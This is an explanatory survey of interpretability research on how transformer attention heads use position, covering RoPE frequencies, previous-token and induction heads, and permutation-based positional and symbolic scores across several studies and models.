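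Four of the eight heads, which García-Carrasco and colleagues call letter movers, attend to the capital letter of the right word and copy it. The model can use the letters already written to find the right word for the second and third letters, but it has none for the first, so it must rely on position to choose among the three capitals.

To find where that position information comes from, they first swapped the position embeddings of the first and third capitals. The most important letter mover, head 8.11, attended almost exactly as before. They then swapped how much the two capitals attended to the first token of the text in certain earlier heads. This exchanged only two numbers per head, but it changed 8.11's attention considerably. With both swaps together, the average prediction for the first letter changed from the first word's initial to the third word's. Swaps involving the second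 word had little effect, perhaps because the swapped positions are closer together.

The result fits the calculation for a uniform head, whose attention to the first token shrinks with position. But it concerns a word's place in the text rather than its distance from the current token, so it does not show that head 8.11 is distance-based.

Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 are the circuit's previous-token heads. All three help carry each capital letter forward to the next word's capital, two tokens later, either because they act one after the other or because the earlier two are imprecise.

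### How rotations single out an offset

RoPE makes it possible for a single head to find a fixed offset without any help from earlier layers. It splits each query and key into two-dimensional pieces and rotates each piece at its own frequency θ, measured in radians per token. Take one piece, and let the query start at angle α and the key at angle β. At positions i and j their angles become α + iθ and β + jθ. A dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the piece contributes

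$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big((i-j)\theta+\alpha-\beta\big).$$

Now write d for the offset i − j, and suppose the weights set the key ahead of the query by β − α = d₀θ. The contribution becomes

$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big((d-d_0)\theta\big),$$

which is largest at offset d₀. A previous-token head needs keys that start one rotation step ahead of the queries. Over one token, RoPE turns the query by exactly that step, and the two line up.

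The head needs a high frequency θ to pick out its offset sharply. For d₀ = 1, the cosine is 1 at offset 1 and cos θ at offset 2, so the gap is about 0.46 with θ = 1 and about 0.00005 with θ = 0.01. Putting 90% of the attention on one token among 100 takes a gap of 6.8. To reach that gap between these two offsets, the head would have to multiply the cosine by about 15 at θ = 1 and by about 136,000 at θ = 0.01.

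The problem with a high frequency is that its cosine repeats every 2π/θ tokens. At θ = 1 the period is 6.28 tokens. An offset six beyond the preferred one gets a cosine of 0.96, and an offset 44 beyond gets 0.9998, because 44 is almost exactly seven periods. Adding frequencies with different periods mostly solves this, because their cosines all peak at d₀ and are mostly out of phase elsewhere. The last column of the table shows the average cosine for the eight highest frequencies (from 1 down to 0.60) in a standard RoPE head with 256 dimensions.

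| Distance from the preferred offset | θ = 1 | θ = 0.01 | Average of eight fast frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.99995 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 0.00 |
| 44 | 0.9998 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The cancellation is never complete. *WavePrune* proves that, if queries and keys are constant, the score comes arbitrarily close to its maximum at infinitely many other offsets, whatever the frequencies. Some of these offsets are small enough to affect attention in practice. In Qwen3-8B, head 20 of layer 0 is a previous-token head, but its attention map, averaged over 100 book passages of 4,096 tokens, also has faint parallel lines where it attends to many larger offsets.

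The lines disappear when each frequency counts only for tokens within one full period. *WavePrune* applied this change to five models without retraining and improved the long-context scores of four, with Qwen3-8B rising from 35.7 to 40.0. The fifth, Llama3.1-8B, fell from 38.2 to 35.2. In a test on small models trained on sequences where each number depends on the previous four, models with the change kept 82.8% of their attention to nearby tokens when the sequence length doubled, compared with 76.7% for models without it.

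### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues studied Gemma 7B and found that trained models build positional heads from high frequencies. Each head in Gemma 7B has 128 frequencies, from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. For each frequency, the product of the query and key lengths in the corresponding two-dimensional piece limits how much that frequency can affect the score, so the researchers measured those lengths on ten Shakespeare quotations.

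Most of the length was in the lowest frequencies. The highest frequencies stood out mainly in the first and last layers. In the first layer, they stood out in two heads, one attending to the current token and the other to the previous token. Barbero and colleagues report that high-frequency use was a remarkably consistent way to spot positional heads. They also found a current-token head in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B that relied on high frequencies.

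They prove that, within any fixed text length, RoPE can make a current-token or previous-token head as sharp as desired if the vectors are aligned as derived above and are long enough. To check whether Gemma does this, they compared each score with its upper limit, the score that perfectly aligned vectors of the same length would get. In a first-layer head that attends to the current token, scores reached about 70–80% of the limit for most tokens. In the previous-token head, scores reached only 18–45%.

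The alignment in the previous-token head is thus much looser than in the construction. Barbero and colleagues expected this, because the head has to reproduce a separate rotation for every frequency. The alignment is still close enough for the head to favor the previous token over the current one. In their example, the previous token's score was higher by at least 10 at every position, so the current token received less than 0.01% as much attention.

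The same model has a head that uses both position and content. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start of the text otherwise. The high frequencies appear to pick out the previous position, while a low frequency of about 0.0002 radians per token favors the start token at almost any distance. An apostrophe in the previous position scores about 7, the start token about 2, and other tokens between about 0 and −12.

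RoPE has no built-in preference for nearby tokens comparable to ALiBi's penalty. Barbero and colleagues show that for random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every offset. Many people believe that RoPE makes attention decay with distance, as its designers argued. That argument applies when queries and keys start out aligned.

High frequencies are useful but perhaps not essential. Barbero and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch and removed the fastest quarter of the frequencies from one, leaving none above about 0.1 radians per token. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 4.459 on Wikipedia, compared with 4.463 with all frequencies and 4.859 with no position encoding. On a second dataset, it did slightly worse than the version with all frequencies. They did not report how this model's previous-token heads worked.

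### The mark of the encoding on the weights

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, compared the weights of previous-token heads across seven models. Apart from position encoding, a head's score for two tokens depends on its query and key matrices only through their product M = W_QᵀW_K, because the score is proportional to xᵢᵀMxⱼ. A matrix like this can stretch vectors, rotate them, or do some of both. Its eigenvalues λ separate the two, since their imaginary parts come from rotation. Li measured the rotational share

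$$D=\frac{\sum|\operatorname{Im}\lambda|}{\sum|\lambda|},$$

which is 0 if all eigenvalues are real. Random query and key matrices score about 0.61.

Li ranked each model's heads by D and found where the five heads with the highest previous-token scores fell in that ranking. The table gives the median percentile of those five. A high percentile means more rotation than in most of the model's other heads.

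| Model | Position encoding | Median percentile of D for the top five previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Learned absolute | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on a quarter of the dimensions | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on a quarter of the dimensions | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all dimensions | 79 |

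The two groups do not overlap, and the same holds for the top one, three or ten heads. Li attributes the difference to how each encoding represents position. With learned embeddings, a head can match each position with its neighbors without rotation. This match favors the next and previous tokens equally, but the mask hides the next one. ALiBi adds the distance penalty to the score separately, so the queries and keys need no positional structure. With RoPE, the head has to set its keys ahead of its queries, which leaves rotation in M.

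Seven models are a small sample. Even if the encoding made no difference, the three RoPE models would rank as the top three by chance one time in 35, and no test of this kind could give a stronger result with seven models. Only one of them has ALiBi, and only one applies RoPE to every dimension. The pattern also holds only for the strongest previous-token heads. Across all heads in a model, the correlation between D and the previous-token score does not distinguish the encodings.

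The measure also does not show how an individual head works. Head 4.11 is at the 22nd percentile, as expected if it matches position vectors. But a head that matches content copied by earlier heads could score low for the same reason, and the experiments with averaged embeddings favor the second explanation.

To test whether the rotation matters, Li removed its effect from one head at a time in the three RoPE models. The cosine derived earlier has two parts:

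$$\cos\big((d-d_0)\theta\big)=\cos(d_0\theta)\cos(d\theta)+\sin(d_0\theta)\sin(d\theta).$$

The first part has the same value at offsets d and −d, while the second distinguishes earlier tokens from later ones. The ablation removed the second part. For θ = 1 and d₀ = 1, removing it lowers the value at offset 1 from 1 to 0.29 and moves the peak to offset 0, where the value is 0.54.

Among all heads, the largest effect on predicting repeated random sequences came from one of the two strongest previous-token heads in every model.

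| Model | Head | Previous-token rank | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Ablating RoPE's directional part changed the loss by less than 0.01 for 92–99% of heads in each model. It had almost no effect in Llama's top previous-token head, which is in layer 0, a layer Li considers too early to supply the induction circuit. Other strong previous-token heads also showed almost no effect, perhaps because they duplicate one another. The directional part is therefore important in particular heads, but a head can attend to the previous token without being important for this task.

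GPT-2 has no RoPE phase to remove, so Li instead made M symmetric, which makes it give the same result for a pair of vectors in either order. Doing this in head 4.11 raised the loss on repeated sequences by about 50%. Therefore, even with learned embeddings, head 4.11 does not rely only on symmetric matching.

Li tracked the rotation through 22 training checkpoints each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. At first every head looked random. Between steps 512 and 1,000, the score of the eventual previous-token head jumped from 0.37 to 0.95 in both models. Over the same steps, its share of directional RoPE content went from among the lowest in the model to the top tenth. Nothing in the weights had indicated earlier which head it would be. Much of the contrast with other heads developed afterwards, as rotation declined in the rest of the model but not in the previous-token heads.

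Li trained two-layer attention-only models under constraints designed to block the usual solutions, with five runs per condition. Each sequence had its own random rule for which token follows which, so the models had to learn induction. With learned embeddings, the circuit formed after 600 steps without constraints and after 1,740 when M was forced to be symmetric. With RoPE, the unconstrained circuit formed after 940 steps. Forcing symmetry made it 1.66 times slower, and suppressing the directional part of RoPE made it about 1.4 times slower.

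The circuit formed under every constraint, and all the models ended with strong previous-token heads. In the RoPE models with a symmetric M, attention by offset looked the same as without the constraint, because RoPE itself still distinguished earlier from later tokens. In the models without the directional part, attention followed a different pattern but still peaked at offset 1. A sum of cosines alone can peak there. For example, cos(d/2) − 0.3 cos d equals 0.70 at offset 0, 0.72 at offset 1 and 0.67 at offset 2. It has an equal peak at offset −1, which the mask excludes.

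These small models also complicate the explanation of the seven-model comparison. Contrary to Li's prediction, the solution they found fastest with learned embeddings was not symmetric. The large models with learned embeddings ended up with more symmetric heads after about a thousand times more training data. The encoding apparently makes some solutions easier to reach but does not determine which one a model uses.

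### From offset 1 to other distances

The RoPE mechanism extends most readily to other distances, because the derivation does not require d₀ to be 1. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance, there is a key that makes the attention weight largest at that distance.

Cheng and colleagues found heads at offsets 0 to 4 in three trained models. In these heads, queries and keys vary little from one token to the next before RoPE rotates them. In each model, a single direction accounts on average for more than 90% of the squared size of either the queries or the keys. Token content therefore has little influence on the score, which becomes a sum of cosines that depends almost entirely on offset. This also explains why the heads keep working on random tokens. High and medium frequencies contribute most of the score's peak, and low frequencies contribute very little.

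The near-constant vectors arise differently in different models. In the first layer of Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, all token embeddings share a component along one direction, and these heads' query and key matrices amplify it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, large constant biases in the queries or keys outweigh the differences between tokens. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, gradient descent produces heads with a fixed offset in a simplified transformer with RoPE.

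They extend the account to the weak peaks beyond offset 500, but there is another explanation for some of these peaks. A head built to look one token back will also have faint peaks at offsets where its frequencies realign, and *WavePrune* argues that some of the distant lines in attention maps are by-products of this kind. Most models it tested did better without these lines, which supports this view. A peak at offset 937 is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to look 937 tokens back.

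The look-back-two head is the best example beyond offset 1 with learned embeddings. It is in the first layer, so it can get information about distance only from position vectors and the mask. Its attention is spread over offsets 1 to 3, as one would expect when neighboring position vectors are similar.

Broad kernels are easier to build because they need no precise match. It is enough for scores to rise toward later tokens, as they do with ALiBi's penalty or in GPT-2's first layer. RoPE's low frequencies could also produce a broad kernel. For example, at θ = 0.01 and d₀ = 0, a cosine multiplied by 10 lowers the score by only 1.2 over 50 tokens, so a token 50 places back would get about 30% as much attention as the current one. These RoPE figures are calculated, not measured in a model. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that heads use the low frequencies mainly to match content.

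By contrast, the method of heads 2.2 and 3.3, in its simple form, works only for offset 1. These heads can exclude the current token because its content is already in the query. To look two back, a head would also have to exclude the previous token, which it could recognize only if an earlier head had copied that token's content forward. No known head combines several rough two-back heads into a precise one, as head 4.11 does for offset 1. The comparison of seven models, the ablation of RoPE's directional part and the training checkpoints cover only previous-token heads, so it remains open whether heads at other offsets show the same pattern in their weights.

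## Scoring a head by permuting its input

A direct way to test whether a head follows position or content is to rearrange the tokens it can see and record where its attention goes. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues developed this idea into a definition, a theorem and a pair of scores in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers* (2026, first released in November 2025).

### Invariance and equivariance

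For a query at position n, let S(k, j) be the attention score the head would give to the vector from position k if that vector were at position j, where k and j range over the n − 1 positions before the query. In the original order, every vector is at its own position, so the scores are S(1, 1), S(2, 2) and so on.

A head acts positionally on this input if, for every permutation π of the earlier vectors and every earlier position j,

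$$S(\pi(j),\,j)=S(j,\,j).$$

The score at a position is then the same whichever vector is there, a property known as invariance. The head acts symbolically if

$$S(j,\,\pi(j))=S(j,\,j).$$

Here the score belongs to the vector and goes wherever the vector goes, which is equivariance.

In "Ada Lovelace met Charles Babbage and Ada", suppose "Lovelace" and "and" swap places while the final "Ada" stays in place as the query. A previous-token head still attends to the sixth position, which now holds "Lovelace". A symbolic head that attended mainly to "Lovelace" shifts its attention from the second position to the sixth.

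The definition applies to a head on one input, so the same head can act positionally on one text and symbolically on another. It also keeps the query fixed, so the position a head attends to can depend on the current token. A head that attends three tokens back from the token "3" and five back from "5" acts positionally both times, but it has no fixed offset, so its offset profile would be spread out. A head that always attends to the first token of the text is also positional.

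The position encoding affects what the definition can detect. Without one, the score depends only on the vectors, so every head is symbolic on every input. With RoPE, a head acts positionally if all its keys are equal before rotation. Some of the short-range heads that Cheng and colleagues studied nearly meet this condition, since their keys hardly vary between tokens.

Learned absolute position embeddings complicate this test because they put the position inside the vector. If a GPT-2 vector moves, its position information moves with it, so the attention of a previous-token head that reads this information would follow the vector, and the head would count as symbolic. In the first layer, a researcher could permute the token embeddings and leave the position embeddings in place, but later layers mix the two. Urrutia and colleagues scored only models with RoPE.

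### Why a head cannot be both

Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can be both positional and symbolic only if it gives every earlier token the same score. For each permutation and position, they measure how far the head departs from each ideal:

$$\delta^{\text{pos}}(\pi,j)=S(\pi(j),j)-S(j,j),\qquad \delta^{\text{sym}}(\pi,j)=S(j,\pi(j))-S(j,j).$$

The theorem bounds the variance of the original scores:

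$$\operatorname{Var}(S)\le\frac{\lVert\delta^{\text{pos}}\rVert^2+\lVert\delta^{\text{sym}}\rVert^2}{(n-1)!\,(n-1)} .$$

There are (n − 1)! permutations and n − 1 positions, so the denominator is the number of departures of each kind. The right side is therefore the average squared departure from positional behavior plus the average squared departure from symbolic behavior.

A case with two earlier tokens shows why this holds. Suppose vector A scores 4 at position 1 and vector B scores 0 at position 2, so the variance is 4. If the vectors are swapped, a positional head must still give position 1 a score of 4, while a symbolic head must still give B a score of 0. Suppose the head instead gives both vectors a score of 2 after the swap. Each score then differs by 2 from both the positional and the symbolic prediction, so the squared departure is 4. The other permutation leaves the order unchanged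 and has a departure of 0, so the average squared departure from each prediction is 2. The two averages add up to 4, which equals the variance.

The general proof takes the same two steps. It changes the vector at a position, then moves that vector to its own position. If neither step changes the score, all the original scores must be equal, so the softmax produces uniform attention.

The conclusion is weaker in long texts if the departures are small rather than zero. To give one token among 100 90% of its attention, a head must score it about 6.8 above the rest, as calculated earlier, but the variance of the 100 scores is only about 0.46. For the same 90% among 1,000 tokens, the variance is about 0.08. A sharp head can therefore have small average departures of both kinds, because most positions add almost nothing to the average.

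The theorem also allows heads that are neither purely positional nor purely content-based. For example, the head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token only if it is an apostrophe depends on both position and content. Permuting its input therefore changes its scores, but the scores don't simply move with the vectors.

### From the definition to a score

Trained heads rarely satisfy either equation exactly. Urrutia and colleagues therefore score how close each head comes, using attention weights instead of raw scores.

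The method divides a prompt into blocks of consecutive tokens and averages the last token's attention weights within each block. The average for block k is dₖ. The method then swaps two blocks, i and j, and recomputes the averages. If the blocks differ in length, the boundaries shift so that each new average still covers one whole block.

This gives three pairs of numbers: v = (dᵢ, dⱼ) before the swap, v′ = (d′ᵢ, d′ⱼ) at the same two places after it, and ṽ = (dⱼ, dᵢ), which is what the weights would be if they had moved with the content. The scores compare v′ with the other two:

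$$\text{POS}=\sum_{\text{swaps}}\alpha\,\cos(v',v),\qquad \text{SYM}=\sum_{\text{swaps}}\alpha\,\cos(v',\tilde v).$$

The cosine is 1 when two pairs have the same proportions. Since attention weights are never negative, both scores lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the two blocks have weights of 0.10 and 0.50. If the weights stay put, the positional score is 1. The symbolic score compares (0.10, 0.50) with (0.50, 0.10):

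$$\frac{0.10\times0.50+0.50\times0.10}{0.10^2+0.50^2}=\frac{0.10}{0.26}\approx0.38 .$$

The table adds some other outcomes.

| Outcome of the swap | Weights before | Weights after | Positional | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay put | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.50 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Weights move with the content | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Weights even out | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
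| Weights stay put but fall tenfold | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.05 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Weights equal throughout | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth row shows that the cosine does not depend on size. A head's attention to the two blocks can fall by nine-tenths and the head can still get a perfect positional score. For the same reason, two blocks that receive almost no attention could count as much as two that receive most of it.

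The weighting α is a softmax of |dᵢ − dⱼ|/τ over the swaps, so swaps between blocks with very different weights count more. A lower temperature τ strengthens this effect. If two swaps have gaps |dᵢ − dⱼ| of 0.40 and 0.02, the swap with the larger gap gets 98% of the total α at τ = 0.1, but only 59% at τ = 1.

The two scores are not independent. For any swap, they add up to

$$\cos(v',v)+\cos(v',\tilde v)=\frac{d_i+d_j}{\lVert v\rVert}\cdot\frac{d'_i+d'_j}{\lVert v'\rVert}.$$

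Each fraction is 1 if all the weight is on one block and √2 if the weights are equal. The sum is therefore between 1 and 2, so no head can score near zero on both. If a head concentrates on one block of each pair, the sum is close to 1, and a high positional score forces a low symbolic score whatever the head is doing.

### Moving tokens or moving vectors

The definition involves permuting the vectors that enter a head. Permuting the prompt's tokens and running the model again can give a different result, because earlier layers then compute new vectors.

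An induction head shows the difference. In the original example, it attends from the final "Ada" to "Lovelace" at position 2. Suppose we swap "Lovelace" with "and" at position 6. If we swap only the vectors entering the head, the vector for "Lovelace" still records that "Ada" came before it, so the head attends to "Lovelace" at position 6 and looks symbolic. If we swap the tokens and rerun the model, "and" now follows the first "Ada", and the previous-token head records this in the vector for "and". The induction head then attends to "and" at position 2, the same position as before, and looks positional.

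Urrutia and colleagues define each head's score on the vectors from the layer below, but they describe making alternative inputs by exchanging parts of the prompt, which suggests that they reran the model. In the first layer, this gives the same score as permuting the vectors directly. In later layers the scores can differ, though the swaps exchanged whole statements, so most of each token's immediate context moved with it.

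### Heads in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

The prompts tested binding, the ability to track which attribute belongs to which entity. Each prompt listed 256 names and colors, one pair per line, such as "Alice likes the color Red", and ended with a question about one person's color. Each line was a block. Urrutia and colleagues picked nine evenly spaced lines, asked about each in turn, and made nine swaps per question.

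In Gemma-2-2b-it, which has 26 layers of eight heads each, heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, and heads in late layers were more symbolic. The scores also depended partly on the prompt. Symbolic behavior dominated when the question was about the first line, and positional behavior gradually replaced it as the relevant line moved toward the end.

Urrutia and colleagues also scored Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. In all four, symbolic behavior predominated when the question was about the first line.

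The two scores were negatively correlated across Gemma's heads. The formula for the sum makes such a correlation likely for any set of sharply focused heads, so the result supports the exclusion theorem less strongly than Urrutia and colleagues conclude.

These results are also less informative about previous-token heads than about heads that attend far back. The prompt ends with "Alice likes the color", or the same words with another name, so the second-to-last token is "the", which is in the answer line and not in the lines that changed places. A previous-token head puts most of its attention on that token, so its scores depend on the little attention left for the list. If that remainder is spread almost evenly, the head scores high on both measures.

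### Behavior and RoPE frequency

A RoPE head's attention score is a sum over frequencies, so we can treat each frequency as a small head and measure its positional and symbolic scores. Urrutia and colleagues did this for every head and found that relatively high frequencies were associated with positional behavior and low frequencies with symbolic behavior. This extends to whole models a pattern that Barbero and colleagues had seen in particular heads of Gemma 7B.

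In head 0 of layer 12 in Gemma-2-2b-it, most of the length of the keys is in the lowest frequencies, which behave symbolically, but some is spread over intermediate frequencies, which behave positionally. Together, these frequencies give the head fairly high scores for both symbolic and positional behavior.

At the highest frequencies, some heads scored high on both measures, which suggests uniform attention by the exclusion theorem. Averaging over blocks probably contributes to this. A frequency of 1 radian per token completes a turn in about six tokens, roughly the length of one line, so its peaks and troughs largely cancel within each block. A frequency essential for finding the previous token can therefore look uninformative at this scale.

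Li found the link to high frequencies in the weights of previous-token heads. Across the heads of three RoPE models, the previous-token score correlated at 0.42 to 0.53 with the share of directional RoPE content, and in Llama-3-8B the correlation for high frequencies was 0.68. *AdaRoPE* argues from simplified retrieval tasks that heads with different roles need different frequency ranges, and proposes letting each head learn its own.

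### Tasks that require position, content or both

The frequency pattern in trained language models is a correlation, so Urrutia and colleagues tested whether frequency determines what a head can do. They designed three small tasks and trained one-layer models with a single head and a single RoPE frequency on them.

The index task gives a list of symbols followed by a number j, and the answer is the symbol at position j. A symbolic head cannot solve this task because permuting the list changes which symbol is at position j but leaves the head's output unchanged. A positional head can solve it with equal keys and a query whose angle depends on j, so position i gets the score cos(θ(j − i)). The frequency θ must be low enough that the angle makes less than one full turn over the length of the list, or more than one position could get the highest score.

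In the retrieval task, the model sees pairs of a symbol and a number, followed by one of the symbols, and must return the matching pair. A symbolic head with no position encoding can solve this by matching content, but a positional head cannot. If the correct pair swaps places with another, a positional head still attends to the same position, so its answer changes when it should not. This proof assumes a very simple model. Urrutia and colleagues construct a rather artificial exception in which a general feed-forward network follows the head.

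In the partial induction task, the symbol occurs at least twice with different numbers, and the answer is the pair from its last occurrence. The head must match content to find the occurrences and use position to choose between them, so neither a purely positional nor a purely symbolic head is enough. A head can do both with two frequencies, a zero frequency that matches content and a low, nonzero one that slightly favors later positions.

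Training gave the same results. On sequences of 32 tokens plus a query, models with low frequencies failed at the index task and models with higher ones failed at retrieval. On partial induction, the model with one frequency failed, while a model with two frequencies, one of them zero, succeeded as long as the other was not too high. Because only the frequencies changed, this is causal evidence, but it is limited to one-layer models.

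"High" is relative here. A full turn over the 33 positions is about 0.19 radians per token, far below the frequencies near 1 that separate neighboring tokens in the previous-token construction. A head needs a slower rotation to choose among 32 places than to distinguish the last token from the one before it.

For heads with unsuitable frequencies, accuracy also depended on the answer's position. It was lowest for answers in the middle of the list when the frequency was too low for the index task, and highest in the middle when the frequency was too high for retrieval. The first pattern resembles the tendency of language models to miss information in the middle of a long prompt, but this similarity does not show that the two have the same cause.

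### Heads that emerge during training

In a May 2026 follow-up, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues tracked the scores during training. They trained a 12-layer RoPE model with one head per layer on a number task, and a second copy on a letter task. Both tasks require the model to follow a chain of one to four hops.

In the number task, the sequence is a row of letters followed by a row of numbers. The last number is how many places to step back. If that leads to another number, the model steps back again by that amount, and so on until it reaches a letter, which is the answer. In the letter task, each token is a pair. The second letter of the last pair matches the first letter of the next pair to visit, and the chain ends at a pair containing a number.

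At first, all heads had high scores on both measures and nearly uniform attention, as the exclusion theorem requires. By the time accuracy peaked, each head had one high score and one low score. The letter model had only symbolic heads, while the number model had both kinds.

The number model learned one-hop problems first, then two, three and four hops, as more positional heads appeared. The letter model learned all four almost together, when the last symbolic head it needed formed in the final layer. This timing links pure heads to success but doesn't prove that purity causes success, and the evidence comes from one trained model per task.

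In the number model's attention patterns, a positional head attends back by the number of positions given in the current token and copies the token there if it is a letter. Successive layers repeat this, moving a letter along the chain, and symbolic heads in later layers preserve the answer at the last position. The positional heads are distance-based heads whose offset varies with the current token. Their preferred offset comes from the RoPE cosine derived earlier, with d₀ equal to the number.

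The frequencies are consistent with this account. In the number model, the average frequency was between 0.87 and 1 in the first four layers, where the positional heads are, and about 0.005 in the last seven. In the letter model, it was about 0.09 in the first layer and at most 0.012 in the others.

### Why longer inputs hurt positional heads more

Urrutia and colleagues proved that single-frequency heads can carry out both operations up to a chosen length, and then compared how these constructions fare on longer inputs. Their measure, called discrepancy, is the largest gap between the top attention score and the runner-up on inputs of a given length n. For vectors of length 1, they show that

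$$\Delta_{\text{number}}(n)\le\min\!\Big(1-\cos\theta,\;\frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\Big),\qquad \Delta_{\text{letter}}(n)\le 1-\cos(\omega-n\theta),$$

where ω is 2π divided by the size of the alphabet.

The n² comes from how rotations repeat. If we divide a circle into n equal arcs, two of the n + 1 angles 0, θ, 2θ, …, nθ must fall in the same arc, so some offset of at most n tokens brings the rotation within 2π/n of a full turn. The cosine there is within 2π²/n² of its maximum, so a token at that distance from the right one scores almost as high. Slowing the rotation does not help, because it makes neighboring tokens hard to distinguish, an effect the 1 − cos θ term captures.

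For the letter task, position only interferes with the content match. A slow rotation interferes little, and with no rotation the bound does not shrink at all. The table uses an alphabet of eight letters and a frequency of 0.0027, the letter model's average in one of its early layers. For the number task, the n² term determines the bound at all three lengths.

| Input length | Upper bound on the gap, number task | Upper bound on the gap, letter task |
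|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.068 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.13 |

To test the prediction, Urrutia and colleagues added tokens before the part of the sequence that contained the answer. The added tokens didn't change the required hops, and the model didn't need to attend to them. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to a length of 850, 53 times its training length. The number model hardly generalized beyond the training length.

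The theorem predicts which model does better, but not the length up to which it stays accurate. At a frequency of 0.0027, the letter bound falls to zero at about 291 tokens, yet the trained model was still accurate at 850. The single-frequency construction is only a rough guide because the trained model has many frequencies, several layers and vectors of different lengths.

### Accuracy in large language models

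Urrutia and colleagues then gave one-hop versions of the tasks to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with instructions, worked examples and reasoning switched off. The models had to answer in a single token. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Model | Numbers, length 32 | Letters, length 32 | Numbers, length 100 | Letters, length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
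| GPT-5.5 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.86 |

At length 100, accuracy on numbers was not far above the 0.04 expected from guessing among 26 letters. Accuracy on letters was higher at every length from 16 up, but it also fell as length increased. At length 300, it was 0.40 for GPT-5.4, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The choice of models favored the letter task, because Urrutia and colleagues included only models that scored at least 85% on letters at length 16 and set no such requirement for numbers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored only 0.55 and 0.40 on numbers at length 12, the shortest tested, so length is only part of their difficulty. A longer list also presumably required counting back farther, whereas in the comparison with the small models the distances stayed fixed as the input grew.

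The most important limitation is that nobody measured attention in these three large models. The scores, attention patterns and frequencies for the small models come from inside the network, but the only measurement for the large models is accuracy. Accuracy would also fall if a model had learned to count poorly or if its tokens did not match the items in the list. The results are consistent with a weakness of positional heads under RoPE, but they do not show that such heads caused the errors.

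### Related tests without swaps

*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) estimates, without running the model, how much a RoPE head could depend on position. At each offset, it splits the combined query-key matrix into the part without rotation and the change that rotation makes. The measure ρ is the squared size of the change relative to the part without rotation, averaged over offsets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If ρ is zero, the scores cannot depend on position at those offsets for any input, but a head with a high ρ may still ignore position on a given text.

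Across four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ρ and a head's induction strength ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. In each model, the ten strongest induction heads all ranked in the bottom 30% by ρ, and in one model they all ranked in the bottom 7%. This fits the view that induction heads are symbolic once an earlier layer has recorded the preceding tokens. Bento did not test whether ρ also identifies previous-token heads.

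Thornton (2026), in *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, uses a shift instead of a swap. The test moves the rows and columns of a head's average attention matrix by the same number of places and measures how much the matrix changes compared with a random one. Because query and key positions move together, a head that depends only on distance passes, while a head that always attends to the first token fails. A swap test at a single query would count both heads as positional.

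By this test, only seven of 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and ten of 208 in Gemma-2-2B are positional. The ten Gemma heads are spread through the middle layers, whereas the block swaps gave high positional scores mainly to early layers in the instruction-tuned version. The two methods evidently detect different properties.

Averaging also has a drawback, because it can make a head that matches tokens look positional. The seven heads in GPT-2 Small include head 4.11, but also first-layer heads 1 and 5, which attend to copies of the current token. Thornton analyzed 64 tokens at a time. In a text this short, a token often has no earlier copy, so such a head mostly attends to the current token, and its average probably resembles that of a head that always attends to offset 0. Swapping an earlier copy with another token would reveal the difference.

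### One score for every distance

A head can have a perfect positional score without being a previous-token head. For example, at position 20, one head might put 0.90 of its attention on position 19 and 0.02 on position 10, while another does the reverse. If swapping the tokens at positions 10 and 19 changes neither head's weights, both heads get a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of 0.04. The first attends mostly one token back and the second mostly ten back, but their scores are the same because neither formula depends on distance.

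A broad head may look partly symbolic. In the slowly decaying head described earlier, two tokens ten places apart have weights in a ratio of 0.60 to 1. Swapping them gives a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of 0.88, although content has no effect on the head.

Attention from a single query also cannot show whether a head depends on distance or absolute position. A head that attends from position 20 to position 10 might always attend ten tokens back, or it might always attend to position 10. A query at position 30 distinguishes the two, because the first head would attend to position 20 and the second to position 10. An offset profile would peak at 10 only for the first head.

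## What reversal predicts for each kind of head

Swapping tokens shows whether a head follows position or content, but not how far back it looks. Reversal reveals more about distance because it moves every token to a predictable position. Most of the predictions below are derived from the definitions of the head types. No published study appears to have reversed the tokens of a text and tracked every head of a large trained model, so measurements exist for only a few of these predictions.

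### What each operation keeps

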